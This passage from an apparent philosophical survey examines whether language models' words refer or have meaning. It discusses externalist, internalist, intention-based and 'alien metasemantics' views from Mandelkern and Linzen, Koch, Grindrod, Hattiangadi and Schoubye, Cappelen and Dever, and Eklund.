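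Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024) that the training text is more than bare form, because people wrote it and used its words to talk about things. Suppose some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a friend called Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from an article that consisted of that one sentence. The proof was actually Gödel's, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything. Luke knows nothing that would single Peano out, but he got the name from people who used it for Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this connects his words to the man. A language model gets the name in a similar way, from text by people who used it for Peano.

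They think such histories may be enough for reference. If reference also needs an intention, they think it must be a slight one, roughly an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They leave open whether a model could have it. Unlike Cappelen and Dever, they find the standard externalist theories plausible for language models without modification.

Ostertag (2025) objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history doesn't explain even human reference. He relies on the idea that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a difference between them. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so John's untreated syphilis can explain why he has paresis and José, who didn't have syphilis, does not, but it can't explain why he has paresis and another untreated patient doesn't. Likewise, history can explain why "water" refers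 to H₂O rather than XYZ, since nobody on Earth has come across XYZ. But everyone who has come across H₂O has also come across oxygen, so history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether "water" doesn't apply to pure oxygen because ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who wouldn't use the word that way. But chemists use the word more or less strictly depending on the experiment, so ordinary speakers would somehow have to defer to the right uses and ignore the others.

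This is a problem for anyone who thinks that causal links alone fix reference. It is less of a problem for language models in particular, because it concerns how people first gave "water" its meaning. Presumably they were interested in the liquid, not one of its ingredients. Mandelkern and Linzen could count those interests as part of the word's history and hold that the model inherits the resulting meaning, just as Luke inherited "Peano" without knowing how anyone had first picked Peano out.

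Ostertag's other objection does concern the model. Kripke's theory requires a deferential intention. Ostertag accepts that one could reject this requirement, as Cappelen and Max Deutsch do, but then the favourable conclusion depends on a revision of Kripke's theory.

### What the intention is for

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model can inherit the reference of names without having any intentions. He assumes that models have no mental states, at least in the human sense. He also considers only *semantic reference*, which is what a word itself stands for, even if the speaker has something else in mind. If someone mistakes Tom's brother for Tom and says "Tom is late for work", the name still stands for Tom.

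Koch concludes that Kripke's theory requires an intention only when speakers first pick up a name. They must then intend to refer to whoever other people refer to with it. They don't have to intend to refer to someone they can identify, since the man in the marketplace can't distinguish Feynman from other physicists. People use familiar names automatically, and Koch doubts that they form even the less demanding intention each time. After picking up the name, they go on referring to the same person unless they decide to use it differently, as the aardvark's owner did. A model that can't form intentions can't make that decision, so it easily satisfies the condition for continued reference.

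Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to continue its existing use. Koch thinks a language model's design takes the place of this intention, because training adjusts the model until it uses words as the training text does. On his reading, Kripke required the intention only to exclude people who knowingly depart from established use, and engineers can prevent such departures by how they build the system. Koch acknowledges that engineers could also train a model to depart from human usage, so his conclusion depends on how they actually train models.

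He extends the argument from names to words such as "gold" and "tiger", since a model doesn't have to introduce these words either. It doesn't need contact with a sample of gold if it can inherit the word's reference from people who had such contact. Drawing on work by Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, he adds words for social kinds, such as "money", whose reference people can also fix by examples.

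Koch believes Kripke could agree with all this. But Koch has replaced "the speaker intends to continue the existing use" with "something ensures that the existing use continues", which is a small abstraction. He also openly borrows Cappelen and Dever's method to adapt Evans's theory of the dominant source. Evans used "information" to mean beliefs and similar states, while Koch counts statistical data about which words occur near a name. His argument is therefore close to the human theory but alters it slightly.

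It is also unclear which use of a name the training continues. The training text contains "Napoleon" as a name for the emperor, for his nephew Napoleon III and presumably for some pets. If a model uses the name as the text does, it uses it for all of them, so something has to connect each output with the right chain. Sometimes the conversation can make that connection. Koch suggests that a chatbot could take over a name from a user's message and keep its reference for the rest of that chat. If the user has been describing her aardvark Napoleon, the reply "Napoleon needs more termites" is plausibly about the aardvark. But if two Napoleons have come up in the conversation, a reply such as "Napoleon was short" might refer to either.

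### Linguistic without mental intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, distinguishes *mental intentionality*, which belongs to states such as beliefs, from *linguistic intentionality*, which belongs to words and sentences. He thinks philosophers have mostly asked whether language models meet the conditions for mental intentionality, as Coelho Mollo and Millière did when they applied teleosemantics to the models' internal states. He finds it implausible that the models are sources of mental intentionality, but he argues that their outputs can still be meaningful because linguistic intentionality depends on a language that already exists.

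Theories of mental content must explain how a state, such as a frog's visual state, comes to be about something without borrowing its content from a language. That standard may be too strict for words, since somebody who says "uranium" can rely on what other people have done to give the word its meaning. Grindrod therefore tests the models against two theories of language.

Evans gave the first in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), some years after his account of the dominant source. He thought a name belongs to a practice with two kinds of participant. *Producers* know the bearer and use the name for her when they meet her. Lucie's colleagues recognise her, call her Lucie and bring news of her into the practice. *Consumers* have only heard or read the name. A clerk at a debt agency who finds Lucie's name on a list can talk about her, but he depends on people who can identify her. He can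 repeat and combine what others have told him but cannot add anything from his own acquaintance with her. A practice can outlive its producers, and everyone who talks about Napoleon today is a consumer.

On Grindrod's view, a language model can use a name meaningfully but can't act as a producer. This puts it in roughly the position of someone who knows about Napoleon only from books. The restriction seems to depend on what the system is connected to. A model that received images from a camera and regularly matched Lucie's face with her name would be doing at least part of what producers do.

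Evans, however, was describing people who manifestly intend to take part in a practice. If that intention is essential, calling the model a consumer doesn't avoid Ostertag's objection to Mandelkern and Linzen. A defender of Grindrod would have to say that a system can take part in a practice because of how it came to use the name, whatever it intends.

Millikan's theory of language puts less weight on the speaker's intention. According to her, people keep reproducing a word because it has been useful often enough to both speakers and hearers. They go on saying "rain" partly because others learn about rain from it. Each new use copies earlier ones and inherits their function, even if the speaker has another purpose. For example, "It's raining" is still about rain when a liar says it to keep somebody indoors.

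On this theory, it matters whether a model's words are copies of the right kind. They plausibly are, since the model prints "rain" where it does because of how people have used the word, and companies keep such models running partly because users learn things from them. A parrot that squawks "rain" has copied the word too, but its owner probably encourages it because she finds it funny. One could therefore accept that the model's word has its usual function but doubt that the parrot's does. The difference lies in why people keep the copying going, and inspecting the model or the bird wouldn't reveal that.

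Neither theory helps much with SmartCredit. The numeral "550" has an established meaning in English, but it stands for a number, not Lucie's creditworthiness. If lenders share a convention for reading credit scores, the 550 might get some of its content from it. But that convention would concern how people read the number and wouldn't explain what the network had learned to detect.

The two can also differ when a system displays ordinary words. Suppose an engineer changes the duck recogniser's display to show "goose" instead of "duck". If the displayed word keeps its English meaning, the system now falsely labels ducks as geese, although the network responds to photographs exactly as before. That might be the right account of the displayed word, but it leaves out how the network responds to ducks. A system that outputs steering commands doesn't use human words, so any content it has must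 come from another source. Bottom-up and top-down theories are both meant for such cases.

### The internalist reply

Chatbots use many words that don't work like names. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and words for kinds. The name "Peano" can be traced back to a person, but it is much less clear what "democracy" or "love" can be traced back to. Baggio and Murphy think such words trace back to concepts in people's minds. Words like "here" and "us" raise a different problem, because they depend on where the speaker is and whom she has in mind. It isn't obvious what place a chatbot could be describing when it prints "it's cold here".

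Baggio and Murphy also deny that causal histories explain reference, even for names. As internalists, they hold that words prompt people to use concepts, and that people, not words, refer. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks, but the reader suspects that Luke had something in mind. Baggio and Murphy argue that language models lack the cognitive systems that let people relate words to the world, so neither the models nor their words refer.

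One of Baggio and Murphy's arguments against externalism concerns John and James, who are chasing each other. John chases James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so Baggio and Murphy infer that the descriptions reflect human cognition more than the external world. An externalist can answer that John's pursuit of James and James's pursuit of John are two events, even if they happen at the same time and in the same field. The example therefore doesn't give an externalist much reason to change her mind.

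Another argument concerns what makes a theory of reference true of someone's words. "Peano" may refer to Peano because of a causal chain, but causal chains matter only because speakers are disposed to treat them as mattering. Cappelen and Dever made a similar observation about possible humans who cared only about descriptions. Baggio and Murphy hold that the speaker's own mental states at the time of speaking must settle which theory applies, and that a language model has no such states. But an externalist could reply that the community's dispositions settle this for everyone who uses its language. Luke has probably never considered how names work, and he may rely on others for this too.

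Baggio and Murphy still want people to be able to assess a chatbot's claims. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography had no connection with Peano, the biography would be true or false only under some reader's interpretation, which they think leaves too much to readers. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* electrons without the model or its words referring to electrons, because the text concerns whatever the same claims would concern if people had made them. Mandelkern and Linzen might accept much of this. If the text is about electrons and can be wrong about them, it has much of what people want from content, even if we reserve the word "refer" for people.

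Some internalists are more favourable to the models. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a word can get its meaning from its role among other words, and that models can learn these roles from text. Their argument is most plausible for "and", because a model can follow the word's usual rules of inference.

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reject this argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. An electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1.

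| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 and 0 in a logic gate might be high and low voltage, or a bright and a dim lamp, and neither has to represent truth or falsity. Even if they do, somebody has to decide which is which. A gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 stands for true, but "or" if 0 stands for true. So this pattern of inputs and outputs gives "and" its ordinary meaning only if the sentences that "and" joins can already be true or false, and it is disputed whether a model's sentences can be.

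### The case against meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models don't have those intentions and attitudes.

It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, so her intention must settle what "bat" meant. Similarly, Sita can truly say that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall, provided she means for his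 age.

They extend this to language in general. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and could belong to endlessly many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English but footwear in Canadian English. They think the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking, but she still can't mean whatever she likes. If she is in Toronto and has no reason to expect her listeners to think of a car, she can't use "boot" to mean a car's trunk.

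Few people think about conventions when they talk, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow the attitudes to be *implicit*, meaning that someone can have them without being able to put them into words. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment. She intends to talk about the animal simply because her thought involving the animal concept leads her to say "bat".

The case of the window shows that Sita's intention prevails over the context when the two conflict, but context might still settle a word's meaning when there is no intention behind it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. But the user meant something by the question, and only one reading of the answer makes sense as a reply to it. If context decides meaning only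 where intentions are absent, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about Sita but wrong about the chatbot.

They base the second premise on how models work. A model receives text divided into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, not whether those strings have meaning. It turns the tokens into vectors, and the same kind of network can process vectors that encode images or proteins. They think the model has no way to tell whether its vectors encode language or, in one of their examples, the brain activity of a fish. Training also rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it has implicit beliefs and intentions at all, they are about which tokens go together.

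They contrast this with how Sita answers when somebody asks the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. She interprets the names, remembers where the places are and which train connects them, and reports what she believes. A model computes how likely various tokens are to come next, and usually picks one with some randomness. Sita might choose her words freely too, but all her possible sentences express the same belief.

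Part of this argument relies on too simple a picture of the models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that the letters of "bat" get the same vector whether the word concerns an animal or a piece of equipment. This is true of the vector that enters the network. But Grindrod explains that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, then replaces each word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding text. In outline, the new vector for word i is a weighted sum:

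zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from word j, and the weight aᵢⱼ depends on how strongly the network relates word i to word j. The network repeats this process through many layers. The words "cave" and "flew" can therefore make the vector for "bat" in "Out of the cave flew a bat" differ from the one in "The batsman picked up his bat". This difference removes one reason to think the network can't distinguish the two uses, though it doesn't establish that either vector is about anything.

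The point about fish is also doubtful. Nerve impulses from the eye are much like those from the ear, and none carries a label identifying its source, yet a brain represents colours and sounds through how it processes the impulses and what they are connected with. The second premise depends on what happens inside particular models, so evidence could count against it. Suppose researchers found that a model had a state that tracked where the university is, and that this state regularly led it to print the right directions. That would resemble the way Sita's belief leads to her answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the state has content, but they would need a theory of mental content to do so.

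### Deference and apparent meaning

The deferential intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require is implicit too. When Luke reads about Peano, he acquires a concept that leads him to use the name "Peano". If he later gave an aardvark the same name, he would acquire a second concept, and his use of the name would depend on which concept was active. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model has nothing comparable. They add that a general intention to belong to a community wouldn't settle what "bat" means, since the community uses the word in more than one sense.

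Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for a speaker who doesn't know what she is saying. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, she can report "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which sort of bat it was. The earlier speaker's intention then determines what her report means. They regard such cases as rare, and Sita at least intends to defer to the earlier speaker. But a defender of language models could argue that the models' outputs usually depend on other people's intentions in this way.

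One objection to Cappelen and Dever's appeal to dominant sources uses the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the main source of what a model associates with the name, the model might refer to Ali even when it is giving another Muhammad his credit score. The objection is good against a theory that considers only the training data. It is less effective if the other man's file also counts as a source, as Lucie's did in the SmartCredit case.

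Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbot outputs seem meaningful because readers give them *ersatz meaning*. Someone who finds an English sentence in an ant's trail can't help reading it, although she knows that the ant meant nothing. She pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. This pretence is often useful with chatbots. A reader who takes "bat" to mean the animal in an answer about flying mammals may learn something true, while one who takes it to mean sports equipment gets an obvious falsehood. A reader should choose the interpretation she can expect to gain the most from, but she isn't discovering what the output really means.

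This explains how a meaningless output could inform someone. It also allows for errors of a sort, since a chatbot can make a false claim about bats within the pretence. But it gives an odd account of disagreement. If two readers interpret an output differently, neither can be wrong about what it means, and one interpretation can be better than the other only if its reader gains more from it. Users who complain that a chatbot gave them false information usually think their complaint is about more than their own pretence.

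Other philosophers compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intended nothing, and Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) think a model's output can similarly derive its meaning from human text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves Carson's words, whereas a model responds only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same connections and outputs as a model trained on English.

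An externalist can accept this, since the two models could differ in content just as Putnam's inwardly identical people do. The example also requires more than it seems to, because people write about rain when it rains and about prices when they shop. Their texts would hardly have the same statistics if "rain" meant cheese, unless their world or interests were also very different from ours.

### A requirement of consciousness

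A stricter human condition would exclude any system that isn't conscious. John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that a state has content of its own only if it is conscious or could become conscious. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O under that description, although water is H₂O. Searle thought that facts about nerve cells and behaviour couldn't distinguish the two desires, and that they differ in how things seem to the person. Critics can reply that the desires affect behaviour differently, since someone who knows no chemistry will reach for a bottle marked "water" but may ignore one marked "H₂O".

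Even if Searle is right, his condition applies primarily to minds. He accepted that sentences on paper have content because people use them to express their thoughts. So the condition would support Grindrod's doubts about mental intentionality in language models, but it wouldn't by itself show that the models' words are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't need the condition, since the implicit attitudes they require may not be accessible to consciousness.

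### Is the intention essential?

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether reference requires the human form of involvement with the world, or whether human reference is only one kind. The same question arises for the intention to use a word as others do. This intention may be part of what fixes the word's meaning, or it may be the human way of keeping later uses in line with earlier ones. Models lack the intention, but that doesn't favour either answer, so other evidence is needed.

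A two-year-old who has just learned to call her grandmother "Nana" refers to her grandmother, though she probably has no thoughts about how other people use the name. If the intention requires such thoughts, then reference doesn't require the intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that her intention is implicit and consists in a connection between a concept and a word. This is reasonable, but the less the intention requires, the harder it is to be sure that a model has nothing like it. They would then have to rely on the claim that the child's concept has content and the model's internal states have none, and an argument about the use of language can't establish that.

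A better case for the intention would hold everything else fixed. Suppose a woman has decided to call her new aardvark Napoleon but hasn't told anyone. At dinner, while her friends are discussing French history, she remarks that Napoleon is rather short. She learned the name in the usual way, and her friends think of the emperor. If she was nevertheless talking about the aardvark, only something in her mind can explain why. If we judge instead that her words were about the emperor whatever she had in mind, the intention matters less than Kripke thought. People may well disagree about this, especially as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker can't mean something her audience has no chance of recognising.

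Even if her intention settles the matter, such an intention might be needed only when someone departs from the established use. Koch can accept this, because he agrees that a contrary intention changes what a name refers to. Refuting him would require a speaker who has no contrary intention and reliably continues the established use, but whose words fail to refer because she lacks the intention to continue it. A parrot isn't quite such a speaker, because it repeats the name "Napoleon" without continuing much of its use. It doesn't combine the name with other words to make new claims or answer questions.

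Koch's remark that engineers could train a model to depart from human usage suggests another test. Suppose the names "Napoleon" and "Wellington" are swapped throughout the training text, and the finished model prints "Wellington lost the Battle of Waterloo." The sentence might be false of Wellington, or a true statement about Napoleon in a new code. The second reading is attractive if a programmer swapped the names to create a code. If a faulty program swapped them and nobody noticed, it is more natural to say that the model has learned a mistake. Yet the training text and the model could be identical in both cases. Someone who judges the cases differently must think that intention still matters, though the programmer's rather than the model's. Someone who thinks continuity of use is enough must give the same answer in both cases, and must explain whether the model has continued the name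 or its pattern of use.

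## The possibility that no shared level exists

Some philosophers abstract from human theories of content, some start from a general condition, and some apply the human theories unaltered, but they all expect one account to cover both people and machines. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever consider the possibility that no such account exists. If a system differs enough from us, any description that fits both it and us might be too empty to explain anything, just as there may be no single explanation of why Lewis's madman and his Martian are both in pain. They call the paper exploratory and want to show that AI systems could differ from us this much, not that any existing system does.

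Such a system could have *alien content*, which no human expression or thought has, or *alien metasemantics*, a way of fixing content that differs in kind from the human ways. It can have either without the other. Suppose a Martian has a sense that people lack, points at something, and names the quality she detects with that sense. Kripke's account would explain how her word got its content, even if no human expression has that content.

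For the opposite case, Cappelen and Dever use GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Much of its training text came from Common Crawl, which archives web pages. They suggest that the way the archive's software extracts and stores text might help to fix what the model's outputs mean, perhaps in a way nobody could fully understand. The output "snow is white" might then mean that snow is white, as it does in English, but for a reason that has no human counterpart. They don't explain how archiving could do this. Its influence on the training isn't enough, just as a librarian who chooses a school's books affects which words the children learn but doesn't determine what those words mean.

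### Contents that people lack

Imagine that people in a community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers give an AI system all the data they have, including medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, social media posts and the movements of cars. It reports a single crucial factor, which it says is present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might fit categories such as disease and violence so poorly that no English phrase, however long, picks it out.

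The list of patients, birds and weather might also be an accident of the data. The researchers would have more reason to believe the factor is real if the system marked new cases and people near those cases also died early. Even then, the factor's content would be only mildly alien. The system still sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, so its output works like a predicate. People might learn to apply that predicate from examples, or find a human category that nearly matches it.

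Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, compares such cases to Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed by then. The strange sets that agreed with all of Pat's labels are like grue. A language with a simple word for one of them would be hard to learn, but the word would still be a predicate, so Eklund doesn't call such a language alien. Mahant (2025), reviewing Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, adds that if untranslatable words were enough to make a language alien, some human languages might be alien to each other. The data-mining case therefore gives no reason to doubt that a single theory could explain how predicates get their content.

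Cappelen and Dever's map-making system is meant to be stranger. A map can do without names, predicates and words such as "and" or "every". This system can also redesign its own methods, so it might adopt projections that seem unnatural to us and abandon ordinary geometry. It might draw two towns close together because they are a short walk apart, because they flourished in the same century or because they trade with each other, without marking which. If each symbol's meaning also depended on all the others, nobody could learn the map one piece at a time. Eventually people might not recognise it as a map.

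A map that nobody can read may have ordinary content. An underground railway diagram distorts distances, but a passenger can say what it shows, for instance that one station is two stops after another. According to Mahant, Eklund thinks maps differ from sentences in form but may express the same kind of propositions. Eklund also describes a language in which "mortal senile wise" is a complete sentence. It looks alien, but its speakers might have a convention that a string of predicates means that something has all those properties.

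On a view associated with Noam Chomsky, which Gabe Dupre applies to AI, humans learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to it, whereas language models use general learning methods. Eklund speculates that the models' sentences might therefore look like English but lack its underlying structure. He isn't confident of this, since a general learner could also pick up the usual structure. He takes the possibility more seriously for a language that such systems developed themselves.

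Some content might not be true or false at all. An output might place a constraint on the probabilities that its user assigns, such as

P(rain) ≥ 2 × P(snow)

A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.4 and snow 0.1 satisfies this constraint. But the constraint doesn't predict rain or snow, so no weather could make it false. Eklund notes that this is fairly close to how philosophers called *expressivists* view human language. They hold that certain sentences express a state of mind instead of describing the world, much as "ouch" expresses pain. Eklund would find it more alien if a system's outputs described the world, as ordinary statements do, and still had no truth conditions.

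A follower of Davidson or W. V. Quine might object that we could always translate. Both philosophers described how an interpreter could work out an unknown language from scratch by observing its speakers. Cappelen and Dever reply that the interpreter might see that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of her own categories matched its sorting. She could list everything the system had marked so far, but she couldn't use the list to predict what it would mark next. They also point out that the interpreter can't begin if a system has no beliefs and desires, rational actions or knowledge.

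### Parochial theories and contingent facts

Cappelen and Dever's case for alien metasemantics begins with their point that human names could have worked differently, so that externalism isn't a necessary truth. One can set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Causal chains fix what English names refer to partly because English speakers treat the chains as settling it.
2. People could have treated something else as settling it, such as the descriptions they associate with a name.
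3. So something else could have fixed what names refer to.

In a community that cared only about descriptions, "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt if Schmidt had really proved the theorem. People who learned of the theft would say they had been talking about Schmidt all along. Deference to experts also depends on the community. In Tyler Burge's example, a man thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, and he accepts his doctor's correction that arthritis affects only joints. In another community, he might have answered that this wasn't what *he* meant by "arthritis", and everybody might have agreed.

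The first step is hard to assess because speakers' habits might help make causal chains matter to what a name refers to, or they might only be evidence that the chains matter. Cappelen and Dever observe that the first view seems to assume a kind of internalism one level up, because facts about speakers would explain why externalism is true of their language. If the habits are only evidence, the people in the imagined community might be wrong about their own names, and the argument would need another reason to think they aren't.

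Eklund distinguishes two claims that Cappelen and Dever make. In their book, they complain that existing theories are parochial because philosophers built features of human communication into them. In the later paper, they claim that the facts about what fixes content are contingent. The claims are connected, because if those facts can vary between communities, a theory that fits one community may not fit another. But a theory can be parochial even if those facts are not contingent. Defining clocks by their pendulums is a mistake even if what makes something a clock could not have been different.

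Eklund also denies that the argument shows externalism to be contingent. Suppose the people who care only about descriptions use "water" for any clear liquid that fills rivers. Their word is then true of XYZ as well as H₂O, and the description explains why. But they can use the description only if they already have thoughts about rivers and liquids, and perhaps no creature can have thoughts about anything without the right relations to its surroundings. Once a creature has those relations, internal facts might determine which of its words share a meaning. On this view, content necessarily depends in part on the surroundings, but which externalist theory is true of a language is contingent. An internalist will reject the premise that thought requires such relations, but the example of the two communities doesn't refute it.

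Eklund instead distinguishes a *general metasemantics* from specific ones. A general metasemantics explains what fixes the content of any expression in any possible language, so a single counterexample refutes it. A specific theory covers only some languages or some expressions, as Kripke's covers names in languages like English. Eklund thinks the general theory relates to the specific ones as any general claim relates to particular ones, and doesn't state further facts that make them true. Similarly, a law that drivers must obey the posted speed limit applies both on a road where the limit is 30 and on one where it is 60, even though the council could have chosen different limits.

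This suggests that the two communities in the argument from contingency may share a rule, perhaps that a name's reference is settled by whatever its users treat in practice as settling it. That rule gives Kripke's result for English and the descriptive result for the other community. So the argument shows that specific theories can vary, but it also seems to rely on a general theory to explain why they do.

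Eklund doubts that AI is needed to show that human theories are too narrow. A theory that requires an evolutionary history might be correct about every human and still be wrong about Swampman, the copy of Davidson created by lightning. Eklund thinks Swampman is in one respect the better example, because Swampman is so like us that he seems to have thoughts, whereas people may attribute contents to an AI system only because it is convenient. This argument won't persuade a teleosemanticist who denies that Swampman has thoughts. As Eklund says, Swampman is also no help with alien content, because his mind would have the same structure as ours.

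### One theory with many settings

A single theory with several clauses, which could cover both names and connectives, might also cover different kinds of system. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever describe such a theory as having parameters, or adjustable settings. One could write it as

content of e = F(k, h)

where e is an expression, k is the kind of expression or system involved and h is the set of relevant facts about it. One value of k could cover names in English and another SmartCredit, with its training and its use by the bank among the facts.

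This formula can fit any amount of variation, since a theorist can always add a value of k for a new case. If that counts as a shared theory, a shared level always exists, but only in a trivial sense. A single table that gives a separate answer for every system may not explain why the answers belong together.

Whether there is a higher shared level or no shared level therefore depends on whether the general theory does more than list its cases. One test is whether we can use it to learn anything about a system that isn't yet on the list. The rule about users' practices passes this test for human communities, because explorers who found a new community could work out what fixed the reference of its names by observing how members treated cases of mistaken identity. The rule is less help with SmartCredit, which has no habit of treating anything as settling what its output means. A theorist could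 count the bank's habits instead, but she would need a reason for that choice, and the formula doesn't supply one. The formula also doesn't rule out a value of k for rocks.

### The pet rock

Cappelen and Dever imagine that Alex claims a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth replies that nothing about the rock could make it say anything. It has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and isn't at the end of any chain of uses, and no sensible interpreter would assign it a message. Alex answers that these are all theories about humans and that rocks get their content differently. In a rock, according to Alex, the cluster of quartz crystals at the upper left is what makes the rock say that it's snowing.

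Alex's answer is absurd, but it has the same form as the suggestion about GPT-3 and Common Crawl. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that all meaning requires a speaker's intentions, and anyone who accepts this can dismiss both. Cappelen and Dever can't dismiss them this way, because they want to allow for ways of fixing content that involve no intentions. They accept that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics has to show that it really fixes *content*.

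They begin by comparing two economies. In a modern economy, a recession may consist in rising unemployment and stagnant wages. Hypothetical creatures who live by barter, with no money, banks or jobs, could also have a recession. It might consist in a change in how they barter, but not in their all needing haircuts. We can tell the difference because we know that a recession is a slowdown in economic growth, and bartering, unlike hair, is part of what growth consists in for them.

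Suppose, similarly, that content consists of truth conditions. Whatever fixes content must then explain why an output is true in some situations and false in others. A creature's different reactions to snow and rain could help explain this. The positions of the quartz crystals couldn't, since they are the same whatever the weather. A rock that changed colour when it snowed would come closer, but like the wet pavement, it would only be evidence of the weather and couldn't be mistaken about it.

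Alex might say that his crystals can be paired with truth conditions as easily as anything else. Eklund discusses a more serious version of this point, based on a language invented by the philosopher Agustín Rayo. Its sentences are strings of symbols, all of the same category, and each string corresponds to a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be if the sentence were true. Somebody could pair arrangements of crystals with such sets too. Eklund asks what would make the paired items representations, and sketches three answers:

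- A *superficialist* thinks that a suitable pairing is enough.
- On a *metaphysics-first* view, the items must express propositions, so one needs to know what propositions are.
- On a *cognition-first* view, some possible thinker must be able to use the items as representations.

The superficialist seems to have no good reply to Alex, because a pairing for his rock is easy to find. The cognition-first view handles the rock better. If Alex agreed with Beth to put it on the windowsill, crystals up, whenever it snows, it would carry a message. But the message would come from their agreement, not from anything peculiar to rocks. Eklund is unsure how attractive the cognition-first view is, since it still needs an explanation of what using an item as a representation involves.

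The comparison with recessions works only because we already know what a recession is. It can help with the data-mining system, whose predicate is strange but is still true or false of ordinary things. As Cappelen and Dever admit, it fails if a system's contents have no truth conditions, because then we don't know what its alien metasemantics is supposed to produce.

### What contents are for

At that point Cappelen and Dever turn to the purpose of content. They suggest that people use names to pass on information and build up knowledge about distant things they know imperfectly. Reference through causal chains suits this purpose. If "Gödel" referred to whoever fitted people's descriptions, a single widespread error about who proved the theorem could attach everything they later learned about Gödel's life to Schmidt. This would explain why the causal chain, rather than the descriptions, determines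 what a name refers to, and a similar explanation might work for a machine.

An imaginary AI system that helps guide the global economy illustrates the idea. Its designers say that the content of each output is a probability distribution over sets of strategies for playing certain games. These contents are supposed to be fixed by the simulated games that the system plays, both internally and with other AI systems, and by how the major stock market indices usually react to its outputs.

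Suppose an output gives a probability of 0.7 to strategies in which firms delay investment and 0.3 to strategies in which they invest at once. The output needn't predict what any firm will do, and perhaps nobody can put its content into a sentence. Even if the games and the markets connect the output with these numbers, we can still ask why the numbers are its *content*. The crystals in Alex's rock are also connected with the volcano that produced them, without having the volcano as their content.

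Cappelen and Dever answer that content lets us assess how rationally people act and how they move from one thought to another. The system doesn't act or revise its beliefs as a person does, but its design gives us something similar to assess. It can guide the economy well or badly, and be better or worse at adjusting itself to notice new opportunities. If the harvest fails and the 0.7 drops to 0.2, the change may be a good or a bad response. The proposed contents are plausible if they make the best sense of such assessments. The rock has no task it could do well or badly, so nobody needs contents to assess it.

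This excludes the rock, but it may not exclude enough. Engineers assess a car engine by how well it runs and adapts to cold weather, without supposing that it represents anything. A defender would have to show that the distributions explain the system's successes better than a description of its parts does, as Shea requires of content in general. The defender would also have to compare the distributions with ordinary contents. If economists could explain the system's guidance equally well by reading the output as "firms will probably wait", they would not need to attribute alien content to it.

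The example also uses anthropocentric abstraction, the method it was supposed to replace. Cappelen and Dever say that some of it is needed to get from the human purpose of content to one that also covers the economic system, and they replace human action and reasoning with guidance and self-adjustment. If this works, no single account of how content gets fixed covers both people and the system, but one account explains why each way of fixing it counts. Someone using Eklund's terms could call this shared account a general metasemantics with two specific theories under it.

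A shared purpose isn't guaranteed either. People want to keep track of particular objects, trade information and explain what others do, but they might have had none of these interests. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Cappelen and Dever are more hopeful about lions, which resemble us in many relevant ways, than about the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals. They think today's AI systems are less like us than lions in some respects but more like us in others, because people built them to draw distinctions people care about, such as that between harmless and malignant tumours. If a system had nothing comparable in common with us, one could look for common ground at a still higher level of abstraction, or conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to it.

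### Bridging

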